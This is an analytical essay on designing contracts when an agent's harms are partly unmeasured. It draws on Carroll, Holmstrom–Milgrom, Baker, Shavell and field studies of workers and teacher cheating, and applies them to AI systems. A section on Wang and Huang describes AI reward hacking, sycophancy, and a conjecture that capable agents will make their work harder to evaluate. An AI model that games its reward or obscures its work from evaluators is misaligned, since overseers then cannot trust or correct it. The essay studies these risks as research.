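In Carroll's Theorem 2, the principal observes a list of variables, z₁ to zₖ, the first of which is her output. She may also know a lower limit on what an action costs the agent, and this limit can depend on the average of each variable. Under these assumptions, no single contract guarantees her more than the best affine contract, which is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant:

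w(z) = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ + β

The proof resembles the one for a single variable. For any contract, one region contains every combination of average results and average pay that the contract can produce. A second region contains the combinations that would break the guarantee, where the agent earns enough to choose them, even after subtracting the lowest possible cost, and the principal gets less than she was promised. The two regions cannot overlap, so a flat surface separates them. That surface defines an affine contract whose guarantee is at least as good as the original's.

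Peng and Tang give another proof, which shows where the weights come from. The principal's own output counts at a fixed share α, as before. Every variable also gets an additional weight of (1 − α) times the increase in minimum cost from one more unit of it. For example, if a cleaner process necessarily costs the agent more, his pay should fall by more than the share α of the harm. A variable that is not part of the principal's payoff and gives her no information about costs should be left out of the contract. Carroll also shows that an affine contract need not be a straight line in y. If riskier output is cheaper to produce, y² becomes relevant as a second variable, and the best contract is quadratic in y.

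The theorem allows for unforeseen actions, but the principal's payoff before paying the agent must be one of the observed variables. When actions do harm, this payoff is y − h. Observing many other things about the agent's work does not restore the guarantee unless the principal can work out the harm from them.

A second group of results assumes there are no unforeseen actions. Dütting and colleagues present Carroll's theorem alongside a different justification of linear contracts. In this setting, the principal knows every action, its cost and its average outcome, but not the probabilities behind the average. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) proves that a linear contract has the best worst case here, because expected pay under a linear contract depends only on the average outcome.

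*Linear Contracts in Multitasking* (Zuo 2024) extended this to an agent with several tasks, where the principal sees a separate signal for each task and each signal is correct on average. Zuo's later paper, *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, has a simpler proof and also covers several principals who share one agent. For any contracts the principals use, some set of affine contracts does at least as well for all of them in the worst case. This could suit harms that fall on different people, if each person can measure their own loss.

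Zuo also derives a simple pricing rule. Suppose doubling all the agent's efforts multiplies his cost by 2ᵏ, and each task has a constant value to the principal. The best linear contract then pays him 1/k of each task's value. When k is 2, he receives half the value of what he produces and, if preventing harm is one of the tasks, half the value of the harm he prevents. A principal who does not know what each task is worth can estimate it from her total benefit and the signals, if she corrects for the signals' noise. But she must have a signal for every task and know everything the agent can do.

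### The guarantee when harm is measured

Suppose the principal measures h exactly and knows that it cannot exceed H. The following calculation is original and treats the net outcome, y − h, as the output in Carroll's model. The net outcome can be as low as −H, when the agent produces nothing and does as much harm as possible. His pay cannot be negative, so a contract that pays a fixed share of the net outcome has to include a base amount:

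w = α(y − h + H)

The agent therefore receives αH even for doing nothing. Adding H to every outcome turns this into Carroll's original problem, with a known action that yields E[y] + H. The principal then subtracts H, which she never actually received. Her best share is √(c/(E[y] + H)) and her guarantee is

(√(E[y] + H) − √c)² − H

In the running example, where the known action yields 100 at a cost of 25, the best share is about 0.44 when H is 30. The agent earns 57 from the known action, or 32 after his cost, compared with 13 from idling. The principal keeps 43 if he takes the known action and is guaranteed about 11.

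| Largest possible harm H | Pay for idling | Guarantee, harm measured | Guarantee, harm unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 20.1 | 15 |
| 30 | 13.2 | 11.0 | −5 |
| 56.25 | 22.5 | 0 | −31.25 |
| 100 | 35.4 | −16.4 | −75 |

Hiring the agent is worthwhile until H reaches 56.25 if the principal measures the harm, compared with 25 if she doesn't. Measuring also means that each additional unit of possible harm lowers her guarantee by α rather than by a full unit. If she draws the share at random, as Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues proposed, her guarantee at H = 30 rises to about 28 with measured harm, compared with about 8 with unmeasured harm.

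Measuring harm restores the full guarantee if harm can never exceed the outcome it comes with. The net outcome is then never negative, so the contract needs no base pay. A half share of y − h guarantees the full 25. With unmeasured harm of up to 36 percent of the outcome, she could guarantee only 9.

She also does not need to measure harm on every task. She could audit one task in ten at random, pay the agent αy for every task, and add ten times α(H − h) after each audit. His average pay would be the same as under full measurement. Carroll's agent cares only about averages, so he would make the same choices and her guarantee would be unchanged. With H at 30, an audit that finds no harm earns him a bonus of about 132, which is large but rare. The scheme works only if the agent cannot tell which tasks she will audit and each audit reveals all the harm.

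The case for measuring harm is strongest for an AI system in training. A reward can be negative, so the principal can set it to α(y − h) without adding a base amount or knowing an upper limit on harm. Since rewards cost her nothing, she can again scale them up until the guarantee is close to 100, and this time it covers the net outcome. If the reward has a floor, however, further harm doesn't lower the reward once it reaches that floor, and the principal again faces the problem of an agent who cannot pay.

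### An agent who cannot pay

Paying the agent even when he idles gives him something to lose. Suppose the principal leaves out this base pay and deducts harm from a half share only until the pay reaches zero. With H at 30, the agent may have a free gamble that half the time yields 100 without harm, and otherwise yields nothing and does 30 of harm. His average pay is 25, as much as he nets from the known action, so with very slightly better odds he takes the gamble. The principal is left with about 10. If outcomes can go as high as 200, a riskier gamble leaves her only 2.5. The contract with base pay guarantees her 11 in both cases.

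Lawyers call a person "judgment proof" if he cannot pay what he owes for a harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses how such people behave. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 like one that makes him liable for $30,000. He therefore takes too little care, and he takes up risky activities that he would avoid if he had to bear their full cost. In Shavell's model, under strict liability, the rule that whoever causes a harm pays for it, a person whose assets are below a certain threshold takes no care. Above that threshold, care increases with assets.

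A negligence rule, which makes people liable only if they took less than due care, gives them a stronger incentive to take care. Taking due care removes their whole liability rather than just making an accident less likely, so some people whose assets are less than the possible harm still take due care. But a court has to establish what due care would have been, which is hard for an action nobody foresaw.

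Insurance alone does not solve the problem, because people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, seven tenths of his premium would pay for losses that he would otherwise escape. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares these two rules, which a government could impose. In one example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance he expects to pay only $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, his premium is $5,000, so he has more reason to consider whether the activity is worthwhile.

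Whether he also takes more care depends on whether the insurer can observe his precautions. If it can, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance it would be worth only $100 to him. If it can't, insurance makes him less careful. Requiring a minimum level of assets avoids this problem but shuts out people who could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000.

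In the running example, an agent with some wealth can post a bond that he forfeits if he does harm. When H is 30, each unit of bond adds a unit to the principal's guarantee, until the bond uses up the 32 the agent expects to gain from the contract. If he can bear a loss of 105, she can sell him the project for 75, as in the model without harm, and charge him for all the harm. So once she can measure harm, the remaining problem is the agent's limited wealth.

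An AI system usually owns nothing, so a fine has no effect on it unless it changes the quantity the system acts to increase. Its developer and operator do have assets. Shavell does not discuss AI, but his analysis of vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for harm done by another, suggests when holding the developer and operator liable would help. Vicarious liability puts both parties' assets at stake, and the party with more to lose can insist on precautions if it can observe them. A developer that sees how its customers use its system could refuse to serve a careless operator. Otherwise, it could only raise its price.

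Liability would still leave gaps. A small firm whose agent has access to thousands of customers' accounts may cause far more harm than the firm is worth, and even a rich developer may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. Shavell notes that firms can also shield their assets from claims. He finds less need for asset or insurance requirements when the victims are the firm's own customers and understand the risk, because customers will pay less for a dangerous product. The need is greater for other victims, who can recover their losses only if someone detects the harm and traces it to its source.

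### Charging for side effects in advance

Another answer to an agent's lack of assets is to collect the money before he acts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that sets a toll for each action with external effects, such as a payment, an email or a change to a database. The toll is the estimated risk of the action minus that of a safe alternative fixed in the contract. The alternative to sending an email is saving a draft, and the alternative to a financial trade is a simulated trade.

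The agent starts with a budget. Before each action, the software compares a cautious upper estimate of the action's toll with the remaining budget and allows the action only if the budget covers the estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, carries out the safe alternative, or asks a human. With a budget of 100 and three actions estimated at 40, 50 and 30, the first two go ahead and the third does not. Chen proves that if all the upper estimates are correct with, say, 95 percent probability, the total true toll of the executed actions stays within the budget with at least that probability. Within one account, splitting a large action into many small ones does not reduce the total charge, because the charge depends on accumulated exposure.

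Software of this kind can observe every external action, which the insurer of a human driver cannot do, and Shavell finds insurance most useful when actions can be observed. But the upper estimates still require a known bound on harm, and now they require one for each action. If the risk model omits some kind of harm, the toll on an action that causes it will be too low. An agent that responds to tolls may also end up choosing the actions whose tolls are too low. Chen acknowledges part of this problem, which is that standard statistical methods for setting the estimates generally stop being valid once the agent's choices depend on those estimates. Setting them therefore requires methods that adapt as the agent acts. Chen also doesn't claim that tolls improve outcomes overall. An agent with no safer way to do a task may just refuse it.

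### Whether measurement can keep up

All of these proposals need someone to measure or estimate the harm, and agents with more tools can cause more kinds of harm. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluation will inevitably fall behind. Their model rests on five axioms:

1. The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
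2. The evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. It has limited effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. Each tool adds a dimension, and so does at least some fixed fraction of all pairs of tools, since one tool's output may be a bad input for another.

The agent partly shares the principal's values and partly pursues the evaluation. Let g, between 0 and 1, be the weight of the evaluation in its behaviour. If the principal values a dimension at v and the evaluation rewards it at r, the agent acts as if the dimension were worth gr + (1 − g)v. If the evaluation leaves a dimension out, r is 0 and the agent acts as if it were worth only (1 − g)v, so it puts too little effort into it. Wang and Huang point out that a designer with access to the reward model can compute r in advance and compare it with v. For example, they predict flattery if the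 model rewards pleasing the user more than the principal values it.

Their result about tools depends on the fifth axiom. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A budget for evaluating five dimensions per tool covers 91 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only 10 percent with 100. The covered fraction falls toward zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number. Wang and Huang think spending will rarely grow that fast, because each new tool costs about the same to add while the number of interactions to check keeps growing.

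The fifth axiom is also the easiest to doubt. They defend it by arguing that tools which never interact would give an agent no advantage, but this shows only that some pairs interact. If each of 100 tools interacts with at most five others, there are at most 250 interacting pairs and 350 dimensions, and the same budget of five per tool covers them all. Their argument is stronger for an agent that can combine any two tools than for one whose tools connect only in a few fixed ways.

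The second axiom also has a gap. Wang and Huang say that it covers every possible evaluation, including a single overall score, which they count as one dimension. But if that score is the principal's total value, with every dimension weighted as she would weight it, the agent has no reason to neglect any of them, even though K is 1 and N may be in the thousands. Carroll's theorem relies on such a score, the single number y − h. The model's conclusion holds only if the score omits some dimensions altogether. Most evaluations probably do omit some, but a principal who can observe her total losses does not have to list every way they might arise.

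Their claim that distortion grows as coverage falls does not follow from their proof, which shows only that some distortion exists whenever K is less than N. If the evaluation covers nothing, there is no distortion, because the agent's weights are all (1 − g)v, proportional to the principal's own. The table shows how much the principal's loss depends on the rewards in a simple case where all dimensions are equally valuable, quality is the square root of effort, and g is 0.9. The loss is given as a fraction of the best achievable value. In the middle column, each evaluated dimension carries a reward equal to its value. In the last column, the total reward stays the same however few dimensions the evaluation covers.

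| Dimensions evaluated | Loss, fixed reward per dimension | Loss, fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 26% |
| 10% | 42% | 65% |
| 1% | 23% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

The loss eventually shrinks if the reward per dimension is fixed, because the evaluation matters less and less to the agent. If the total reward is fixed, the loss keeps growing, as Wang and Huang expect. The last column is probably closer to an AI system in training, which pursues its score even when the score covers little of its work. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools to test directly whether its work gets worse in the dimensions that nobody evaluates, but they report no results.

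They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. This would undermine the audit scheme too, because an audit has to reveal all the harm. They acknowledge that their argument for this conjecture is only partial.

In their model the agent can neglect a dimension but cannot make its quality negative, so the model describes careless work better than it describes damage. And for the worst-case guarantee, the number of unmeasured dimensions matters less than the harm they could do. Suppose the principal can measure harm of up to M, while a further R may escape her. The guarantee is then

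(√(E[y] + M) − √c)² − M − R

If the possible harm in the running example totals 30, measuring all of it guarantees her 11, measuring 20 guarantees about 5.5, and measuring 10 guarantees almost exactly zero. With 100 tools and the budget above, 4,550 dimensions go unevaluated. If the possible harm on each is 0.001, the total is less than 5, which she could tolerate. If it is 0.01, the total is more than 45, and hiring the agent would be a mistake by the worst-case test. If the harm on even one of them is unbounded, her guarantee is minus infinity however well she measures the rest.

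## Second view: weaken the incentive

On the second view, a principal who cannot measure all the harm should offer weak rewards, or none, for the results she does measure, because a strong reward for one part of the work pulls the agent away from the rest. The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which starts from a dispute about teachers. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

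Economists also had trouble explaining why fixed pay is so common when good measures of performance are often available. For example, home-remodelling contracts rarely penalize delay, although delays are frequent and can badly disrupt a household. Penalties for delay are common in contracts for commercial buildings. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a homeowner who paid for speed would get a hurried job, while a commercial buyer can avoid this by specifying and checking the quality of the work.

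### Effort that moves between tasks

Suppose the agent puts effort e₁ into one task and e₂ into another. The principal can measure the result of the first task, with some error, but not the second. Together the efforts are worth B(e₁, e₂) to her and cost him C(e₁, e₂). His pay is a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom, unlike Carroll, do not impose limited liability, so the fixed sum can be negative. It divides the gains between the two sides without changing what the agent does, so the principal chooses the α that maximizes the total gain.

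A subscript marks the effect of slightly more effort on that task. B₁ is what another unit of e₁ adds to the principal's benefit, and C₁ is what it adds to the agent's cost. C₁₂ is how much the marginal cost of one task rises when the agent works more on the other, and it is positive when the tasks compete for the agent's time. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task's marginal cost rises as the agent does more of it.

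The agent works on the measured task until C₁ equals α. He works on the unmeasured task until C₂ equals zero, since he earns nothing by going further. If a higher α leads him to put one more unit of effort into the first task, the second becomes more tiring and he cuts back on it by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The principal gains B₁ from the extra effort and loses B₂ on each unit of the cutback. At the best α, her net gain equals the agent's cost of the extra unit, which is α itself:

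α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

This is the rule for an agent who does not mind risk. If he does, a noisy measure makes incentive pay less attractive to him, and the principal has to compensate him for the uncertainty. The full rule, which is equation 7 in the paper, is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

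Suppose a unit of basic-skills teaching is worth 1, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and C₁₂ is 0.5, so that each additional unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-order thinking. If higher-order thinking is also worth 1 per unit and the teacher does not mind risk, the best α is 0.5. With rσ² equal to 1, it falls to about 0.29. If higher-order thinking is worth 2, the best α is zero even for a teacher who does not mind risk. If it is worth 3, the formula gives that teacher an α of −0.5, a penalty for good test scores. But a teacher can lower scores without effort, so a penalty would achieve nothing and the best α is still zero. This is true even when the test measures basic skills perfectly, because higher-order thinking remains unmeasured.

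The formula can also favour strong incentives. When teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative. If C₁₂ is −0.5 and both skills are worth 1, the best α is 1.5. The principal should then pay more for basic skills than they are worth on their own, because the payment also brings her more of the other skill.

### When flat pay is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition goes further and describes a case in which any incentive is a mistake, even if the agent does not mind risk. A builder divides his effort between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which she cannot. She values both, but without any care the job is worth nothing to her, however quickly he finishes it. The builder's cost depends only on his total effort, so an hour spent on care tires him as much as an hour spent on speed. He also likes working up to a point, ē, the total effort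 at which his cost is lowest.

With flat pay, the builder is willing to do ē of work and does not care how he divides it. The homeowner can tell him to divide it the way she likes best, and the job is worth something to her.

Under any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays the builder more than an hour spent on care and is no harder, so he spends every hour on speed and the job is worth nothing. He may also work longer than ē, which adds to his burden. The total gain is therefore lower than under flat pay. If the homeowner penalises speed instead, the builder puts all his effort into care. She could have asked for that division under flat pay, so the penalty cannot leave the two of them better off. Any dislike of risk makes both the bonus and the penalty worse, so flat pay is best.

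The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the builder can freely swap one kind of effort for the other. Under that assumption, a bonus of one cent moves all of the effort, whereas under equation 7 a small bonus moves only a little. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, found a related instability in a model of a manager who oversees several projects. The best incentive schemes in that model are generally "fragile", meaning that a small change in circumstances can make effort collapse.

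Flat pay also needs an agent who will do some useful work without an incentive. If ē were zero, the builder on flat pay would do no work, and a bonus would only get the homeowner a fast and worthless job, so no contract would help her. Models with a single task usually assume that the agent does nothing unless his pay depends on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that this assumption is harmless there because whatever he would have done anyway does not affect the best contract. With several tasks, the assumption can change which contract is best.

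The builder must be willing to work, and he must also divide his time as the homeowner asks when he has no reason of his own to prefer one division to another. Carroll assumes this goodwill when he lets the agent break ties in the principal's favour. In the running example, the known action yields 100 at a cost of 25, so flat pay gets the principal nothing unless the agent also has a useful action that costs him nothing.

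For a language model, the counterpart of ē is its behaviour before anyone adds a reward. Wang and colleagues' model includes a penalty for departing from that behaviour, so a weaker reward moves the language model back towards it rather than towards idleness. How much the principal loses by weakening the reward then depends on how useful and harmless the original behaviour is.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to equipment and other assets whose changes in value nobody can measure. An employee who earns a commission on output has a reason to wear out the employer's machines, so the employer should pay him a fixed wage. A contractor who owns the machines bears the loss himself, so he needs a strong incentive to produce, or he would take too much care of them. As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 percent of additional sales,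 while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive on sales or profits. These comparisons fit the theory, but the two groups of restaurants may differ in other ways. Ownership also can only make the agent bear losses to things he can own, so it would not help with damage to a customer or a stranger.

### A measure that rewards the wrong activity

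In the teaching example, pay for test scores leads to neglect, but a measure can also reward an activity that does damage. Starting in 1992, the economist George Baker developed a model of such distorted measures. In its simplest version, each unit of effort in an activity adds f to true value and g to the measure. With several activities, f and g are lists with one number per activity. The agent's cost is half the sum of his squared efforts, and his pay rises by s for each unit of the measure.

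The agent puts effort sg into each activity. The total gain is then

s(f·g) − s²|g|²/2

where f·g is the sum of the products of the paired numbers and |g|² is the sum of the squares of g. It is greatest at

s* = f·g/|g|²

Suppose the first activity adds 1 to true value and 1 to the measure, while the second adds 1 to the measure but subtracts 0.5 from true value. Then f = (1, −0.5) and g = (1, 1), so f·g is 0.5 and |g|² is 2. The best slope is 0.25, so the agent puts 0.25 units of effort into each activity, and the total gain is only about 0.06. If the principal could confine the agent to the first activity and pay him its full value, the gain would be 0.5. Baker proposed using the cosine of the angle between f and g to quantify how closely they align. Its square is the fraction of the best conceivable gain that the principal can achieve, which is one tenth in this example.

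The principal chose a weak incentive because she knows the second activity does harm. But the agent may also have a third activity that she has not thought of. Each unit of effort on it adds 3 to the measure and subtracts 5 from true value. Under the same contract, he would put 0.75 of a unit into it. This would cost him about 0.28 and destroy 3.75 of value, turning the gain of 0.06 into a loss of about 4.

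| Slope of pay | Total gain, two known activities | Total gain with the unforeseen activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −8.6 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −20 |

Cutting the slope to a tenth of its best value also cuts the loss to about a tenth. It gives up most of the gain from the known activities, but that gain was small. If the principal had known about the third activity, she would have chosen flat pay. Her mistake was leaving that activity out of the formula, which gives the right answer for the activities she put into it.

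Baker's argument for a low slope counts the agent's effort as a loss. The designer of an AI system may not care how hard the system has to work, and its reward costs her nothing. If so, her payoff is s(f·g), which is 0.5s with the two known activities and grows without limit as she strengthens the reward. With the third activity, f·g is −14.5, and every positive reward makes her worse off. Only the sign of f·g then matters, and a moderate reward is never best. A moderate reward becomes best again if harm grows faster than the activity that causes it. For example, if there is no third activity and the second does harm equal to the square of the effort put into it, the designer's payoff is s − s², which is highest at a slope of 0.5.

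### Known trade-offs and unknown actions

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory and Carroll's both use contracts that pay a fixed share, and in both the share is often moderate, but they make opposite assumptions about what the principal knows. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal knows every task, its value and the agent's costs. They justify her linear contract with their 1987 result about an agent who adjusts his effort continuously and can watch his results accumulate. The best contract in that setting keeps his effort constant and pays in proportion to the final total. Carroll's principal knows only some of the agent's actions, and she uses a linear contract to protect herself from the others.

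The two theories also have opposite implications for the share. In the running example, fear of unforeseen actions raised the best share from one quarter to one half. Fear that the agent will neglect an unmeasured task lowers the share, so a principal with both worries has to compromise between them.

Knowing about harmful manipulation in general doesn't solve the principal's problem either. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model can include an agent who wastes resources on distorting the measure, and that the best incentive then balances this waste against useful effort. But to find that balance, the principal has to know the agent's cost of manipulation.

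That cost also determines whether a weaker incentive protects the principal from unforeseen actions. In Baker's model, each additional unit of a harmful activity costs the agent more than the last, so he does less of it when the slope is lower. In Carroll's model, an unforeseen action may cost nothing, and even a 1 percent share can lead the agent to do unlimited harm. Carroll's inequality also applies to a case between these two. Suppose outcomes in the running example can go up to 200, harm has no upper limit, and the principal knows that every harmful action costs the agent at least 60. That cost might be effort, the risk of punishment or a bad conscience.

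Under a share α, the agent can earn at most 200α − 60 from a harmful action, while the known action earns him 100α − 25. He can gain by choosing a harmful action over the known one only if α is above 0.35. At or below that share, the principal has to fear only harmless unforeseen actions, so Carroll's guarantee applies. If the agent breaks ties in her favour, a share of 0.35 guarantees her 0.65/0.35 times his payoff of 10, or about 18.6. With a share of 0.5, she could lose any amount.

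| Least cost of a harmful action | Best safe share | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 18.6 |
| 75 or more | 0.50 | 25 |

Below 50, no share both gets the known action done and keeps the principal safe. At 50, the most productive harmful action costs the agent a quarter of a unit per unit of measured outcome, the same as the known action. A weaker incentive can therefore restore the guarantee only when harmful ways of raising the measure cost the agent more per unit of outcome than honest work. Forging a result often costs the agent much less than producing it, and in those cases a weaker incentive can't restore the guarantee.

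### What people neglect when nobody checks

Experiments with people can test the effects of a known trade-off more easily than those of an unforeseen action, because an experimenter has to decide in advance what to measure. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) ran a direct test, reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, with 126 employees of five Chinese firms that make clocks, alarms and navigation devices. The firms counted each worker's output, but they checked the quality of at most 5 percent of the items and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to examine every item without the workers' knowledge.

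During one round of the experiment, usually a working day, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target averaged 24 percent above normal output, and the bonuses came to about 40 percent of base pay. In another round, each worker received only a letter of encouragement. Half the workers, chosen at random, had the bonus round first.

The bonus raised hourly output by about 16 percent compared with the letter, and raised the defect rate by 72 percent. Defects were rare, with an average rate of 0.9 percent before the experiment, 1.2 percent in the letter round and 1.6 percent in the bonus round. Output rose even after subtracting defects.

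Whether the bonus was a good idea depends on how much a defect costs. If each item can have only one defect, and the defect rate of 1.2 percent rises by 72 percent, then the firm goes from making 100 items with 1.2 defects to making 116 items with 2.4. A defect would have to cost the firm about 13 times the value of an item to cancel the gain, before counting the bonus. A badly folded instruction sheet, one of the possible mistakes at the alarm factory, costs far less than that, but an alarm that fails to go off could cost far more.

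Workers who normally earned a fixed hourly wage produced 29 percent more with the bonus than with the letter, and their defect rate almost doubled. Those who already earned piece rates produced only about 4 percent more, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) kept this finding in the published version. In the model behind the experiment, a worker on piece rates already takes less care than one on a fixed wage, so piece rates may still have lowered the quality of the second group's work before the experiment began.

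The letter of encouragement gives some support to Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do useful work without incentive pay. Workers on a fixed wage raised their output by 21 percent in the letter round, although the letter offered no money. The letter did not raise the defect rate for the workforce as a whole once the researchers allowed for differences between workers. Workers may have produced more partly because they felt managers were watching. The increase in output lasted through the round, but the experiment was too short to show whether such a letter would still work after a month.

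Other experiments found little or no neglect. Hong and colleagues recount an earlier test by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks that managers could check for quality. Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid the referees of an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The reports arrived sooner, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' identities, were no worse. The comments to the papers' authors, who did not know the referees' identities, became slightly shorter. In these studies people took more care with work that the principal could see, even when their pay did not depend on it. The principal in effect measured the second task without writing it into the contract, so the results are weak evidence about harm that she cannot see at all.

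Teaching, the example that first divided opinion, has produced mixed results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports on a Dutch charity that offered prizes to teachers in 50 of 100 Kenyan primary schools, chosen at random. The prizes, which included suits and tea sets, were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a month's salary and depended on the whole school's results in the district exams. By the second year, the schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula that determined the prizes. Their pupils did no better on a separate, mostly fill-in-the-blank exam that didn't count towards the prizes. Teachers missed about as many days as before, roughly one in five, and set no more homework, though three quarters of them said they had. They held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams.

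These teachers responded narrowly, as critics of test-based pay had predicted, but the researchers found no sign that they neglected the rest of their work. Pupils' results on the unrelated exam were no worse than in other schools, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects in either direction. Since many teachers were often absent, they could prepare pupils for exams without taking time from anything else. A teacher who already worked full days might have had to take that time from other work.

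A similar programme in India had better results. According to Glewwe and colleagues, Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that pupils of rewarded teachers also improved on unfamiliar kinds of questions and in subjects that did not count towards the reward. Equation 7 predicts this if the tasks help each other, in which case a strong incentive is a good one. Glewwe and colleagues caution that some of the additional questions were multiple choice, so practice at taking tests may explain part of the improvement.

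### Responses that the designers had not planned for

The Kenyan programme's designers had tried to anticipate abuse. They counted only pupils enrolled at the start, to stop schools from recruiting good pupils for the exam. Teachers could not qualify by moving to a school in the programme. Pupils who missed the exam received a lower score than they could expect from guessing, so that teachers would not encourage weak pupils to leave.

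The designers hoped that last rule would reduce the number of pupils who dropped out, but that number did not change. Instead, more of the pupils who stayed in school took the exam, which accounted for about two thirds of the improvement on the prize formula. This did little harm and may even have helped some poorer pupils who would otherwise have missed the exam. But a designer who looked only at the formula would have overestimated the programme's success roughly threefold. In one school, teachers also arranged with the outside monitors to help pupils cheat.

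*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) examines cheating on a larger scale, in Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000. Jacob and Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and then stalled or fell the next, and whose answer sheets contained suspicious patterns, such as the same run of answers from many pupils. These two signs rarely occur together in classes where no one cheated. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year.

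In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test their method by giving more than 100 classes a second exam, a few weeks after the first, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The classes they most strongly suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading on the first exam, about twice the city average, and lost 16.2 of those points on the second. Classes with large gains but normal answer sheets kept their gains.

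Among the studies with large samples, this comes closest to an unforeseen action that does unmeasured harm. Critics of high-stakes tests had warned that teachers would narrow their lessons, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's trade-off. According to Levitt in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, neither side of the debate had raised the possibility of outright cheating. Yet someone could have foreseen it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher whom officials caught giving her pupils the answers in 1989, and an investigator had retested 23 suspect schools in Chicago in the mid-1980s. Some people knew that teachers cheated, but the scheme took no account of it. Other research, cited by Jacob and Levitt and by Glewwe and colleagues, has better examples of real surprises. School districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on the days of important tests, and some schools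 were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during test periods.

Chicago also provides evidence on whether weaker incentives reduce this kind of harm. In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Schools on probation could be closed and their staff dismissed or reassigned. From 1997 the city also held back pupils in certain grades who did not reach a minimum score. Cheating then rose in classes with low scores, which were most at risk of these penalties, but not in average or strong classes. For a class one standard deviation below the mean, Jacob and Levitt estimate that the two policies raised the probability of cheating on a given test by about 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, respectively. Under the strict definition of cheating used for these estimates, the average rate over the whole period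 was 1.1 percent.

Cheating was also less common where it was harder. It was 65 percent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where pupils took different versions of the exam. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' exams were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. So difficulty deters cheating, as the calculation with a safe share requires, and most teachers either found cheating too hard to be worthwhile or never considered it.

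A worst-case guarantee, however, depends on the agent who finds it easiest to do harm, and some teachers in Chicago must have found it easy. The city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period, and the rule about holding pupils back did not affect teachers' pay. Stakes that low were still enough to increase cheating. Anyone who wanted to deter every teacher by weakening the incentive might have had to remove nearly all of it, and several of the studies that Jacob and Levitt cite suggest that holding schools accountable for scores also raises real achievement. The incentive could stay as it was if proper safeguards, like those for the SAT college entrance exam, prevented most of this cheating, which Jacob and Levitt think is possible at fairly low cost.

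## Third view: limit which actions the agent may take

The third view looks for a guarantee within a restricted set of actions. It extends the idea behind exam safeguards, which make cheating harder whatever the teacher stands to gain. In the running example, if the principal could confine the agent to idling and the known action, she could guarantee herself 75 by paying a quarter share, provided the agent breaks ties in her favour. Without the restriction, the best single contract guarantees her 25 if there is no harm, and nothing if harm has no limit. But she has to describe the restriction without knowing which actions it needs to exclude.

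### Constraints in place of incentives

An employer can encourage a worker to do a task by paying more for it or by removing the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the second method can replace the first. They assume it is easier to ban an activity than to ration it. For example, an office can enforce a rule against personal phone calls more easily than a rule that limits them to 2 percent of the working day.

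In their model, an hour of the worker's time is worth p to the employer, and he earns α for it. He also has private activities that benefit only him, and each additional hour is worth less to him than the last. He continues a private activity until another hour of it is worth no more to him than α. His pay rate alone determines his total hours, so each hour he spends on a private activity is one less hour of work for the employer. She should therefore permit the activity only if its average value to him is more than p per hour.

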